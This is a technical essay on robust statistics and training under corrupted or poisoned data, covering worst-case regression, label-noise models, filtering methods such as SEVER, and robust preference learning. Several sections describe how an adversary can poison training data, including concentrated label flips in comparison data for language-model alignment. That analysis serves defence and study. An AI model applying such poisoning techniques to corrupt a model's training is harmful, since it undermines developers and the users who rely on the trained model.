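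Ridge regression prepares a model for noise in future inputs. Noise already in the training data calls for the opposite correction. In the earlier example with a true slope of 1, input errors of size 0.1 lowered the fitted slope to 0.990. Adding the ridge penalty lowers it further, to 1/(1.01 + 0.01) = 0.980. Subtracting the penalty instead recovers the true slope, 1/(1.01 − 0.01) = 1.

### Planning for the worst inputs

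An adversary can choose the changes uᵢ after seeing θ. Suppose their root mean square (RMS) length is at most η. By the triangle inequality, the RMS residual cannot rise above √L(θ) + η‖θ‖. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each input along θ, in the direction that enlarges the residual and in proportion to its size. Worst-case training therefore minimises

√L(θ) + η‖θ‖.

Neither the residual term nor the penalty is squared. El Ghaoui and Lebret solved this problem in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (1997), and Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues solved it independently in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997).

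The limit on the adversary determines the form of the penalty. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) give each feature (each coordinate of the input) its own limit cⱼ on the RMS change. The adversary no longer has to divide one total limit between features, and the penalty becomes Σ cⱼ|θⱼ|. With equal limits, this is again the square-root lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

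In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) instead limit the change to each data point, which turns the squared loss into the average of (|rᵢ| + δ‖θ‖)². They fitted this objective to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. When the limit applied to the largest change in any one variable, the coefficients were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's as the penalty varied. When the limit applied to the length of the whole change, the coefficients resembled ridge regression's, except that they reached zero at a finite δ.

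### An input that loses all its weight

A model with one parameter shows where that zero comes from. Let the inputs and outcomes each have a mean square of 1, and let their product average 0.6. The average squared error is then

L(θ) = (θ − 0.6)² + 0.64,

so least squares gives a slope of 0.6 and an RMS residual of 0.8. Ridge regression gives 0.6/(1 + σ²). Setting the derivative of the worst-case objective to zero gives

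θ = 0.6 − 0.8η/√(1 − η²),

until this reaches zero at η = 0.6.

| Size of input noise (σ or η) | Ridge slope | Worst-case slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.520 |
| 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.138 |
| 0.6 | 0.441 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0 |

Near θ = 0, raising the slope by a small amount t lowers the RMS residual by about 0.6t. The worst-case penalty rises by ηt, so when η is 0.6 or more, the increase doesn't lower the objective. The ridge penalty rises by only σ²t², which is smaller than the improvement in fit for small enough t, however large σ is.

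The threshold is the budget beyond which the adversary can make the input useless for prediction. If the adversary changes each input x to x − 0.6y, where y is the outcome, the RMS change is 0.6 and the average product of input and outcome falls to zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a feature can receive zero weight if some allowed change would make it irrelevant.

With Ribeiro and colleagues' limit on each point, the threshold is |Σxᵢyᵢ|/Σ|yᵢ|, which is about 0.75 for normally distributed outcomes in this example. This is higher than 0.6 because the adversary can no longer concentrate its changes on the points where they do the most damage.

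### Lower worst-case loss without a steadier minimum

Worst-case (minimax) training left the mean of the ten measurements as easy to move as before. It has a similar limitation in regression. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that letting the adversary change the outcomes too, by a bounded total amount, only adds a constant to the objective, so the solution stays the same however large that amount is.

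The table compares four ways of fitting the one-parameter model. The last column gives the largest displacement when a poisoner changes the outcomes by an RMS of 0.1.

| Objective | Slope | RMS error, clean inputs | Worst RMS error, inputs changed by 0.3 | Worst displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 0.100 |
| Ridge, σ² = 0.09 | 0.550 | 0.802 | 0.967 | 0.092 |
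| Worst case, η = 0.3 | 0.348 | 0.839 | 0.943 | 0.105 |
| Ridge, σ² = 0.722 | 0.348 | 0.839 | 0.943 | 0.058 |

Worst-case training achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, but its minimum moves slightly further than that of least squares. The stronger ridge penalty gives the same slope and the same errors on the original data, but its minimum moves little more than half as far.

This happens because the worst-case solution is itself a ridge solution, with a penalty strength that the data determine. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this automatic regularisation. The strength is η√L(θ)/‖θ‖, evaluated at the solution, so a poisoner who makes the data fit a line better also weakens the penalty. In the worst case the poisoner also raises the least-squares slope, and the displacement is 0.1/√(1 − η²). A poisoner cannot weaken a ridge penalty that is fixed in advance, though that penalty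 still biases the solution, as any shrinkage does.

Poisoned inputs give a similar result. When the changes to the inputs are small, the slope can move by up to their RMS size under least squares, 0.99 times that amount under worst-case training with η = 0.3, and 0.87 times that amount under ridge regression with σ = 0.3.

The penalty may also have no effect on the solution. When a linear model has more parameters than data points, many settings of θ fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for any δ up to a positive threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest norm. If the norm is the ordinary length of θ, gradient descent on squared error finds the same solution when it starts at zero. The imagined adversary therefore adds no stability below the threshold.

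The lasso can make displacement much larger. Suppose a dataset contains the input from the example twice, with the first copy 0.1% larger than the second. With limits of 0.1 per feature, the lasso puts all the weight on the larger copy, so its coefficients are about (0.52, 0). A poisoner who enlarges the second copy by 0.2% changes the coefficients to (0, 0.52), a displacement of 0.73. Ridge regression with σ = 0.1 divides the weight almost equally, and the same attack moves its coefficients by 0.0006.

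Xu and colleagues use duplicated features to prove that the lasso has no useful stability bound for the removal of one training point, whereas ridge regression has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In their construction, the effect of the removal shows up on a new input where the two copies differ, while predictions hardly change on inputs where the copies agree.

Protecting against the worst case also reduces accuracy in ordinary conditions. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) reports that worst-case least squares usually has unsatisfactory average performance. In the example, the error on clean inputs rises from 0.800 to 0.839.

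### Charging the adversary for each change

For neural networks, the worst change to the inputs rarely has a formula. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data, then replace the distance limit with a price γ. Each training point z₀ contributes

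the maximum over z of ℓ(θ, z) − γ‖z − z₀‖².

Each training step takes a data point, climbs the gradient of this expression to find a damaging version of the point, and updates θ as if that version were the real data. If the loss is smooth in the data and γ is large enough, the expression has a single peak that is easy to reach. For networks built from ReLUs, a common component with a sharp corner, finding the exact worst change is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Sinha and colleagues' implementation took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. An infinite penalty on changing labels restricts the imagined adversary to changing inputs.

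For linear regression the maximum has a closed form. When the adversary moves an input by a distance w in the most damaging direction, the expression becomes (|r| + ‖θ‖w)² − γw². It is largest at w = |r|‖θ‖/(γ − ‖θ‖²), and the training objective is

L(θ) · γ/(γ − ‖θ‖²), provided ‖θ‖² < γ.

Adding γη² and minimising over γ recovers the version with a limit η on the RMS change. The result is (√L(θ) + η‖θ‖)², which has the same minimiser as El Ghaoui and Lebret's objective.

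A fixed penalty on input changes and a fixed limit on their size still behave differently. In the one-parameter example, a penalty of γ = 1 gives a slope of 1/3, the same as a limit of η = 0.316. But no positive penalty brings the slope to exactly zero. As θ approaches zero, changing the inputs hardly affects the loss, so an adversary penalized for every change makes almost none, while an adversary constrained only by a limit still changes the inputs as much as the limit allows.

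The Wasserstein limit gives the adversary slightly more freedom than the small-change budget, because the adversary can split a data point and move the pieces separately. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues cite a result that, under suitable conditions, this changes the worst-case loss by at most a constant divided by n. The objective therefore covers nearly the same changes as a small-change budget, but applies them after training.

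### When the data are already corrupted

Blanchet and colleagues attribute the difference between worst-case training and robust statistics to whether the data change before or after training. If the data shift after training, the developer should prepare for the worst dataset near the observed one, by choosing θ to minimise the maximum loss over nearby datasets. If someone corrupted the data before training, the developer can look for a plausible clean dataset near the observed one and fit that, by minimising the loss over both θ and the nearby datasets.

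In the ten measurements, replacing 4.1 with 100 raised the mean to 14.59. Suppose a developer considers every dataset obtained by deleting one value from the corrupted set.

- Minimising the worst average squared error gives 15.56. The imagined adversary deletes 5.9, the value closest to the estimate, which leaves the 100 with more weight.
- Minimising over the deletion as well as θ removes the 100 and gives 5.1.

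Worst-case training thus makes the real attack more effective. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out the same weakness in methods that train against a hypothetical adversary who reweights the data, which provably give more weight to extreme points.

The optimistic approach can also mislead. If it assumes that small input changes have hidden a better fit, the objective in the one-parameter example becomes √L(θ) − η‖θ‖. With η = 0.3, the slope rises from 0.600 to 0.852, whereas worst-case training lowers it to 0.348. If the poisoner had strengthened the relationship, the optimistic correction would add to the damage. Blanchet and colleagues also note that optimistic problems are typically non-convex, so a search may stop at a local minimum that isn't global.

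Developers may have to plan for both corrupted training data and a shift after training. Li and colleagues treat the two separately. They turn the later shift into a penalty on θ, as above, and handle a corrupted fraction ε of the training data by replacing the averages that training needs with robust estimates. For linear models with a convex loss that grows no faster than linearly, their method achieves an error of order √ε in the worst-case loss. This again bounds the loss, not how far the minimum moves.

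### Flipped labels

The gap between random and adversarial errors is especially wide for labels. Suppose each label flips independently with probability ρ, and consider a classifier whose true error rate is τ. It disagrees with the noisy labels when it is right and the label flipped, or when it is wrong and the label did not flip. This happens at a rate of

ρ(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)τ.

If each label is flipped at random with probability ρ, a perfect classifier disagrees with the labels at rate ρ. As long as ρ is below one half, the more accurate of two classifiers still has fewer expected disagreements, so a large enough sample identifies it. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 that learning remains possible at any such rate. The required sample size grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

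When 40% of labels are flipped, the perfect classifier's predictions differ from 40% of the labels, and those of a classifier that is wrong on 5% of examples (τ = 0.05) differ from 41%. This gap reaches three standard errors at about 4,500 examples, or at about 270 if 10% of labels are flipped.

In Valiant's malicious error model, an adversary supplies each training example with probability ε. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can guarantee an error rate below τ only if ε is less than τ/(1 + τ), which is 4.8% for τ = 0.05.

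Two candidate classifiers are enough for the argument if they disagree at a single point that makes up 5% of the honest data. Suppose the adversary supplies 50 of 1,050 examples. About 50 of the 1,000 honest examples fall on that point with the correct label, and the adversary places its 50 there with the opposite label. The data then look the same whichever classifier is correct, and more data do not help. If 50 of the 1,050 labels had flipped at random instead, only two or three of the roughly 52 labels at that point would be wrong.

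An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt needs to corrupt even fewer. Flipping half the labels at the disputed point means corrupting only 2.5% of the dataset. Nader Bshouty and colleagues named this noise model "nasty noise" in 2002, and it corresponds to the fraction budget.

Massart noise lies between random and malicious errors. The adversary sets a separate flip probability for each input, up to a maximum below one half. The correct label remains the more likely one everywhere, so unlimited data would still be enough to identify the best classifier, but finding it efficiently is harder. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos gave the first efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers under this noise without assuming how the inputs are distributed. Its guaranteed error is close to the maximum flip probability, even when the best possible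 error is much lower.

These noise models also differ in how far they move parameters. In a least-squares fit to labels coded as +1 and −1, with independent standard normal inputs, flipping 5% of the labels at random multiplies every coefficient by 0.9 on average. This leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged if it has no intercept, and a coefficient on an irrelevant input stays at zero. Massart noise with a maximum flip probability of 5% can move that coefficient to 0.04, and an adversary who chooses which 5% of labels to flip can move it to 0.21.

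### Noisy preferences between answers

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. In the usual model of these choices, the annotator picks the first answer with probability s(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the first answer's score minus the second's. The loss is ℓ(m) = −log s(m) when the annotator picks the first answer and ℓ(−m) when the annotator picks the second. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), m depends on how much training has raised the probability of the first answer relative to the second.

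Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for labels that flip at random with a known probability ρ. They replace the loss with

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(m) − ρℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ρ).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label. But the correction also magnifies deliberate flips. Flipping one label changes the slope of the ordinary loss by 1 and the slope of the corrected loss by 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 1.67 for ρ = 0.2 and 5 for ρ = 0.4.

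*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) treats corrupted labels as rare outliers. It gives each comparison its own adjustment to m, and a penalty λ on the total size of the adjustments keeps most of them at zero. Minimising over an adjustment limits that comparison's influence on m to λ, much as Huber's loss limits the influence of an outlying measurement.

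The table compares the two methods on a single pair of answers, A and B, where 70% of honest annotators prefer A. It gives the share preferring A that each method infers from a large sample. The correction assumes ρ = 0.2, and the capped method uses λ = 0.5.

| What happened to the labels | Ordinary loss | Corrected for random flips | Capped pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
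| 20% flipped at random | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Adversary flipped 10% towards B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Adversary flipped 10% towards A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 20% random flips, then 10% towards A | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 10% towards A, then 20% random flips | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The correction is exact for the noise it assumes. If an adversary instead flips 10% of the labels towards A, the corrected estimate is that everyone prefers A, so the corrected loss has no minimum and training increases m without limit. The capped method does better in that case but still worse than the ordinary loss, because it discounts honest disagreement as if it were corruption. Its result under random flips is close to 0.70 only by coincidence. With 30% of labels flipped at random, its estimate would be 0.64.

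Capping the pull is more useful when honest annotators nearly always agree. If 99% prefer A and an adversary flips 10% of the labels towards B, the ordinary loss gives A a probability of 0.89, while the capped loss gives it 0.94.

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the adversary acts before or after the random flips. Random flips that come after the adversary weaken its effect, and the correction merely restores it. When the adversary acts last, the correction magnifies the adversary's changes. Xingyu Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, for random flips added deliberately to protect annotators' privacy. They show that corruption after these flips is harder to withstand than corruption before them.

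An adversary can also concentrate its flips on a narrow topic, as in Kearns and Li's argument. Suppose 1,000 of a million comparisons concern one topic and all the honest annotators agree on it. Flipping 500 of those labels makes the two kinds of answer look equally good, although it changes only 0.05% of the dataset. Random flips at that rate would leave all 1,000 labels intact about 61% of the time. A correction based on the overall flip rate ρ would barely alter the loss, since 1/(1 − 2ρ) is 1.001.

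## How well can any method do, and which methods come close?

An adversary can sometimes turn two different clean distributions into the same corrupted one. A method given only the corrupted data must then return the same answer in both cases. If the two correct answers are a distance c apart, the method is off by at least c/2 in one of them, however much data it has. Kearns and Li's bound for classifiers uses this argument, which also limits how accurately anyone can estimate a mean.

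### Limits with 1% of the data corrupted

Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either −0.025 or 0.025. The two bell curves share 98% of their area. An adversary who can replace 1% of the points can turn either curve into the average of the two by moving points from where the true curve is higher to where the other is higher. Nobody can then tell which curve was true, so any estimate is off by at least 0.025 in at least one of the two cases. The median attains this limit because the averaged curve has its median at 0.

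For small ε, no method can guarantee an error below about 2.5ε. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error of order ε is unavoidable for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, even if the adversary can only add points. For an adversary who only adds points, the limit at ε = 1% is about 0.013.

The limit is higher if the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ. Suppose 99% of the measurements are 0, and the remaining 1% are either all 10σ or all −10σ. The mean is then 0.1σ or −0.1σ. If the adversary replaces the 1% with zeros, the data are all zeros in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.1σ in one of them. For other values of ε, the same construction with the nonzero points at σ/√ε or −σ/√ε gives a limit of σ√ε. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% therefore lowers the Gaussian limit a hundredfold, to 0.00025, but lowers this one only tenfold, to 0.01σ.

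Without a bound on the standard deviation, the 1% could lie at any distance, so the error could be arbitrarily large. Every guarantee against an adversary who can corrupt a fixed fraction of the data therefore depends on some assumption about the clean data.

The limits apply to displacement as well as error. If a method gives the correct mean on both clean datasets, its estimate must move by at least 0.1σ under one of the two attacks.

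### Trimming and block averages

Absolute error and Huber's loss limit each point's influence, but on skewed data their minimum is not the mean. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, absolute error is minimized at the median, 0.69, which is off by 0.31 even without an adversary. Trimming the data and averaging in blocks both give estimates closer to the mean.

Suppose 1% of the points are outliers and a trimmed mean discards the top and bottom 2%. Any outlier that remains has 2% of the points beyond it. At most half of those are outliers, so at least 1% of the data are clean points even further out. If the standard deviation is σ, at most 1% of clean points can be more than 10σ from the mean. The remaining outliers are therefore within about 10σ, and together they shift the average by at most about 0.1σ. Discarding up to 4% of the clean points shifts it by at most another 0.2σ.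 The total of 0.3σ is three times the limit of 0.1σ, and both shrink in proportion to √ε.

The median of means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 points are outliers and the defender randomly splits the points into 400 blocks of 25. The outliers spoil at most 100 blocks. The averages of the other 300 have a standard deviation of 0.2σ and, if the clean data are not too skewed, roughly follow a bell curve. The spoiled blocks can push the median up until two thirds of the clean averages lie below it, about 0.09σ above the mean. With only 100 blocks, the outliers could spoil all of them, so the number of blocks has to grow with the number of outliers.

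### Why outliers are harder to find in many dimensions

When each data point is a list of d numbers, the simplest approach is to take the median of each coordinate separately. If an adversary plants 1% of the points far out in every coordinate, those same points shift all d medians, each by about 0.0127. The combined error is a distance of about 0.0127√d, which is 1.27 for d = 10,000.

The geometric median, which minimises the sum of distances to the points, has a similar weakness. Each point pulls on it with a force of one, whatever its distance. Clean Gaussian points lie about √d from the centre, mostly at right angles to any given shift, so if the estimate moves by t, they pull it back with an average force of only about t/√d. If 1% of the data is planted in one direction, those points pull with a force of 0.01. The two forces balance at about t = 0.01√d, which is 1 for d = 10,000.

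Discarding points that lie too far from the centre does not help either. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly all clean points lie at a distance between 98 and 102 from the mean. An adversary can plant 1% of the points at a distance of 100, all in the same direction. Distance does not distinguish these points from clean ones, so they are kept and shift the mean by 1.

John Tukey's generalisation of the median avoids the factor √d by checking every direction, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane write that, until recently, all known efficient methods could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first efficient estimators whose error does not depend on d.

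### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Planted points that shift the mean must lie in roughly the same direction from it, which raises the variance in that direction. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by δ, those points lie an average of δ/ε away in that direction, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the last example, 1% of the points shifted the mean by 1, so the variance in their direction is about 100 instead of 1.

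Filtering uses this in a loop:

1. Compute the mean and find the direction in which the data vary most (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point that reaches it, and start again.

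In the example, the planted points score about 99² = 9,801 each and the clean points about 2 on average. The first round removes all the planted points and, on average, 0.02% of the clean ones.

Filtering can work without finding every outlier. If the adversary plants points at a distance of 100 in random directions, no single direction stands out and the filter may keep them all. But a million such points, making up 1% of the data, would mostly cancel out, shifting the mean by only about 0.001.

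A careful adversary keeps the extra variance just below the filter's threshold. The filter needs some tolerance because deleting the most extreme 1% of clean Gaussian points along a direction lowers the variance by about 0.075, which could offset the variance that planted points add. If the filter tolerates a variance of 1.1, the adversary can place its 1% of the points about 3.3 from the mean and shift the mean by 0.03. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², the clean variance may be much smaller in some direction, so the adversary can place its points about 10σ away without exceeding σ² and shift the mean by 0.1σ. This is why knowing only an upper bound on the variance raises the error from nearly ε to √ε.

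The table gives the error that 1% of planted points can cause in the mean of Gaussian data, leaving aside sampling error.

| Method | d = 1 | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each coordinate | 0.013 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| Geometric median | 0.013 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Filtering, tolerating a variance of 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Filtering still needs more data as the dimension d grows. Even clean samples vary more in some directions than in others by chance, and the mean of n samples has an error of about √(d/n). Diakonikolas and Kane's guarantees require a number of points proportional to d/ε² for Gaussian data, or roughly d/ε for data with bounded variance. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is 100 million and one million points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

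*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that the standard filter also achieves nearly optimal error on heavy-tailed data. Filtering block averages instead of individual points improves the guarantee further. This combines filtering with the block averaging used in the median of means.

### Turning a robust mean into an optimiser

The gradient of the training loss is the average of one gradient per data point, so a method that robustly estimates a mean can also robustly estimate the gradient. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) uses such an estimate at every step of gradient descent. This leaves the loss function unchanged, whereas Huber's approach replaces it.

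They assume that the loss on the true distribution is strongly convex, with curvature between μ and M. They also assume that the estimated gradient is wrong by at most α‖θ − θ*‖ + β. The first term is there because the individual gradients usually spread out more as θ moves away from the minimum θ*. With exact gradients, a step of size 2/(M + μ) multiplies the distance to θ* by at most (M − μ)/(M + μ). The gradient error adds at most 2(α‖θ − θ*‖ + β)/(M + μ) to the new distance. Repeating the step brings the distance down to at most

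β/(μ − α), provided α < μ.

For example, μ = 1 and α = β = 0.1 give a distance of 0.11. A flat direction makes μ small, which magnifies the error and can violate the condition α < μ. The logistic regression loss flattens out for large θ, so Prasad and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded region. They also use a fresh batch of data at each step in their proofs, which they regard as a theoretical convenience.

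To estimate gradients under contamination, they adapt a method by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. The method removes gross outliers, then splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes an ordinary average in the low-variance half and repeats the procedure in the high-variance half until one dimension is left. For heavy-tailed data without an adversary, they use the median of means. Their formula divides the data into 17 blocks for 99% confidence, so an adversary could spoil a majority by planting one point in each of nine blocks.

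In a simulated linear regression with 10% outliers, their method's error stayed near 0.1 as the number of parameters grew, while the errors of least squares, Huber's loss and three other methods rose. The simulation used 1,000 data points per parameter, far more than many applications have.

They also reconstructed photographs of 38 faces after covering up to 28% of each image with randomly placed blocks. Their method's root mean square error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. The outliers in both experiments followed a fixed procedure, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

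### Filtering after training

SEVER (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters less often. It trains a model in the usual way until the gradient is close to zero. It then computes every point's gradient at the trained parameters, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes points with extreme gradients along it. It retrains on the remaining points and repeats until the filter removes nothing.

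The filter works at that stage because the gradients of all the points average to zero at the corrupted minimum. If the clean gradients average g and 1% of the points are outliers, the outliers' gradients must average −99g. The variance along g is then at least 99‖g‖². If clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and the filter stops once the variance is below 4σ², then ‖g‖ is at most 2σ/√99, or about 0.2σ. The corrupted minimum is therefore within about 0.2σ/μ of the minimum for the clean points, by the earlier curvature bound.

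For the mean of the ten measurements, each gradient is the estimate minus the value. When 100 replaces 4.1, the mean is 14.59 and 100 has a score of 7,295, while no other value has a score above 104. The first round always removes 100. About 99% of the time it removes nothing else, and retraining then gives 5.1.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SEVER has at least a 90% chance of finding a point where the gradient of the true loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left over from training. For a strongly convex loss, this puts the parameters within order σ√ε/μ of the true minimum, with no factor that grows with d. The proof assumes that the gradients of the clean data have bounded variance at every θ, not only at the minimum. It can also require an enormous amount of data. For linear regression, the number of points must be proportional to d⁵/ε².

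The experiments used far less data than that, and they removed a fixed share of the points in each round instead of drawing a random threshold. In a regression on 3,084 chemical compounds with 410 features, SEVER's mean squared error rose from 1.23 to 1.42 with 10% planted points, while other defences had errors between 1.51 and 2.33. Once there were enough planted points, most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they removed mainly good data.

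Diakonikolas and colleagues also trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails. With 1% planted points, its error was at most 7.3% under SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% under the other defences, compared with 3% on clean data. With 3% planted points, SEVER's error reached 13.5% in the worst of 48 attacks. In that attack and five others, the model initially classified some planted points correctly, so these points had zero gradient and SEVER did not filter them out. They began to harm the model once the first round had removed other outliers. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

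The researchers devised the regression attack to fool the other defences and took the spam attack from earlier work. They also tuned the settings of both against SEVER, but a new attack designed specifically against SEVER might do better. All these figures measure prediction error, not how far the parameters moved.

### What later methods improved

If the only assumption is that the gradients have bounded variance, no method can improve on SEVER's √ε by more than a constant factor. Later methods therefore had to improve something else, such as speed or ease of use, or make stronger assumptions about the data.

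SEVER's guarantee depends on a threshold that users have no clear way to choose. Osama and colleagues proposed a method that needs only an upper bound on ε. It alternates between fitting the model and giving each point a weight proportional to exp(−loss/λ), where the bound on ε determines λ. In their experiment with a tight cluster of mislabelled points, SEVER's separating line shifted towards the cluster much as ordinary training's did, while theirs barely moved. On their regression data, the two methods performed about equally well. But weighting by loss can fail when planted points fit the corrupted model well, and Diakonikolas and colleagues found that coordinated outliers often have lower losses than real data.

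*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that accurate gradient estimates are enough for robust regression but do not necessarily give the smallest possible error. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) filters the inputs instead of the gradients. The inputs do not depend on θ, so the filtering need not be repeated when θ changes. Filtering the inputs also limits the effect of extreme inputs, which Huber's regression does not.

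*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) reduces the number of filtering rounds and handles streaming data, with applications to linear and logistic regression.

### Small changes and replaced points together

A real adversary might replace a few records and slightly alter all the others. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) study this kind of adversary in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, where a fraction ε of the points are replaced and the rest are changed by η on average.

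The limits for the two kinds of corruption add. For example, with σ = 1, a dataset with 99% of its points at 0.1 and 1% at 10.1 has mean 0.2, and its mirror image has mean −0.2. An adversary with ε = 1% and η = 0.1 can turn either dataset into all zeros by replacing the 1% and shifting the rest by 0.1. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.2 = √ε + η for one of the two datasets.

Nietert and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves this error for the mean, up to a constant factor and sampling error. If the adversary can only make small changes to the data, no method does better in the worst case than using the data as they are. If the adversary can only replace data, a standard filter is enough. To handle both, their algorithm uses a filter that adds up the excess variance over all directions instead of examining one direction at a time.

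The same output works for tasks that depend on more than the mean. If a loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations of the features, the error is of order √(kε) + η. For ε = 1% and η = 0.1, that is about 0.2 for k = 1 and 1.1 for k = 100. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n for k up to 2 but only as n^(−1/k) for larger k, so halving it for k = 10 takes about a thousand times as much data. When Nietert and colleagues apply the algorithm to training, they bound the trained model's excess loss but not how far its parameters move.

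### Using only the protected data

In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (June 2026), Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson studied an adversary with an unlimited corruption budget. An operator designs a controller for a machine from recordings of its sensors. Some recordings are in protected storage, and the adversary can rewrite the others however it likes. The operator knows which recordings are protected.

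The unprotected recordings provably cannot improve the worst-case performance. Whatever they contain, the adversary could have produced them from the output of any model of the machine that fits the protected recordings, by adding the difference between the two. The unprotected recordings therefore rule out none of these models, and a controller that has to work for all of them gains nothing from the unprotected data.

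The operator cannot detect the attack from the recordings either. Suppose two machines each have a first sensor that records pressure. The second sensor records temperature in machine A and temperature plus pressure in machine B. An adversary can subtract the pressure from the second sensor's recordings in machine B, which makes machine B's recordings look exactly like clean recordings from machine A. Shinohara and colleagues also show that no controller designed from the recordings alone can guarantee that an unprotected output stays within safe limits.

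The conclusion depends on there being no limit to how many unprotected measurements the adversary can replace. Suppose a developer has 100 protected measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 unprotected ones. The mean of the protected measurements has a standard error of 0.1. If the adversary can replace at most 1% of the unprotected measurements and the data are Gaussian, the corruption shifts their median by at most about 0.025, and sampling adds a standard error of 0.0125. Discarding the unprotected data would then be a mistake. If the adversary can replace all of them, only the 100 protected measurements are useful.

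Shinohara and colleagues propose first running the machine with a controller based on the protected recordings and collecting new measurements as it runs. From these, the operator can learn how the unprotected outputs depend on the inputs and the protected outputs, reconstruct most of the original recordings, and then use them all. The method works only if the new measurements are free from attack, the machine follows a linear model without noise, and the protected sensors are sufficient to determine its state.

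### Is secure training of very large models impossible?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that very large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. They say such models need huge numbers of parameters and learn from people who are unvetted and who disagree with one another. For instance, people complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and when honest data vary this much, poisoned data can pass for a minority view.

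The central theorem concerns N users who each supply a vector, such as a gradient, of length at most Δ. Of these users, f are malicious, and the learner wants the mean of the honest vectors. Suppose N − f vectors equal −Δ in some direction and the other f equal +Δ. If the f users at +Δ are malicious, the honest mean is −Δ. If they are honest and f of the users at −Δ are malicious, the honest mean is 2fΔ/(N − f) higher. No method can tell these cases apart, so its error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

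El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that Δ grows as √d. For a model with a trillion parameters, Δ is a million, so if one user in a thousand is malicious, the error is at least about 1,000. They conclude that large models are bound to be dangerous and call for a moratorium on their rushed deployment.

The theorem is correct, but the alarming number comes mostly from the assumed length of the vectors. An error of 1,000 is 0.1% of a length of a million, and this percentage is the same for models of any size. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how it affects the model's behaviour, which the theorem does not cover.

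The proof also places all the disagreement in a single direction. When the minority is honest, the honest vectors have a standard deviation of about 63,000 in that direction. If vectors of the same length varied equally in all trillion directions, the standard deviation in each would be 1, and the √ε limit would be about 0.03 instead of 1,000. Random differences between users who each supply little data are often spread across many directions, while a shared political or cultural divide may be concentrated in a few. Measuring how real gradients vary would show which case is more realistic.

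Filtering may still not protect the developer, because its guarantee for bounded variance needs roughly d/ε vectors. In this example that is 10¹⁵, or more than 100,000 for every person alive.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training in general is at least as hard as estimating a mean, which is a special case of it. This rules out a method that secures every training task, but a particular task may be easier than the worst one. They also accept that secure learning is possible when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. The ambiguity in their proof disappears if the developer can verify who supplied the data. They recommend certifying data providers, which would turn some of the unprotected data into protected data.

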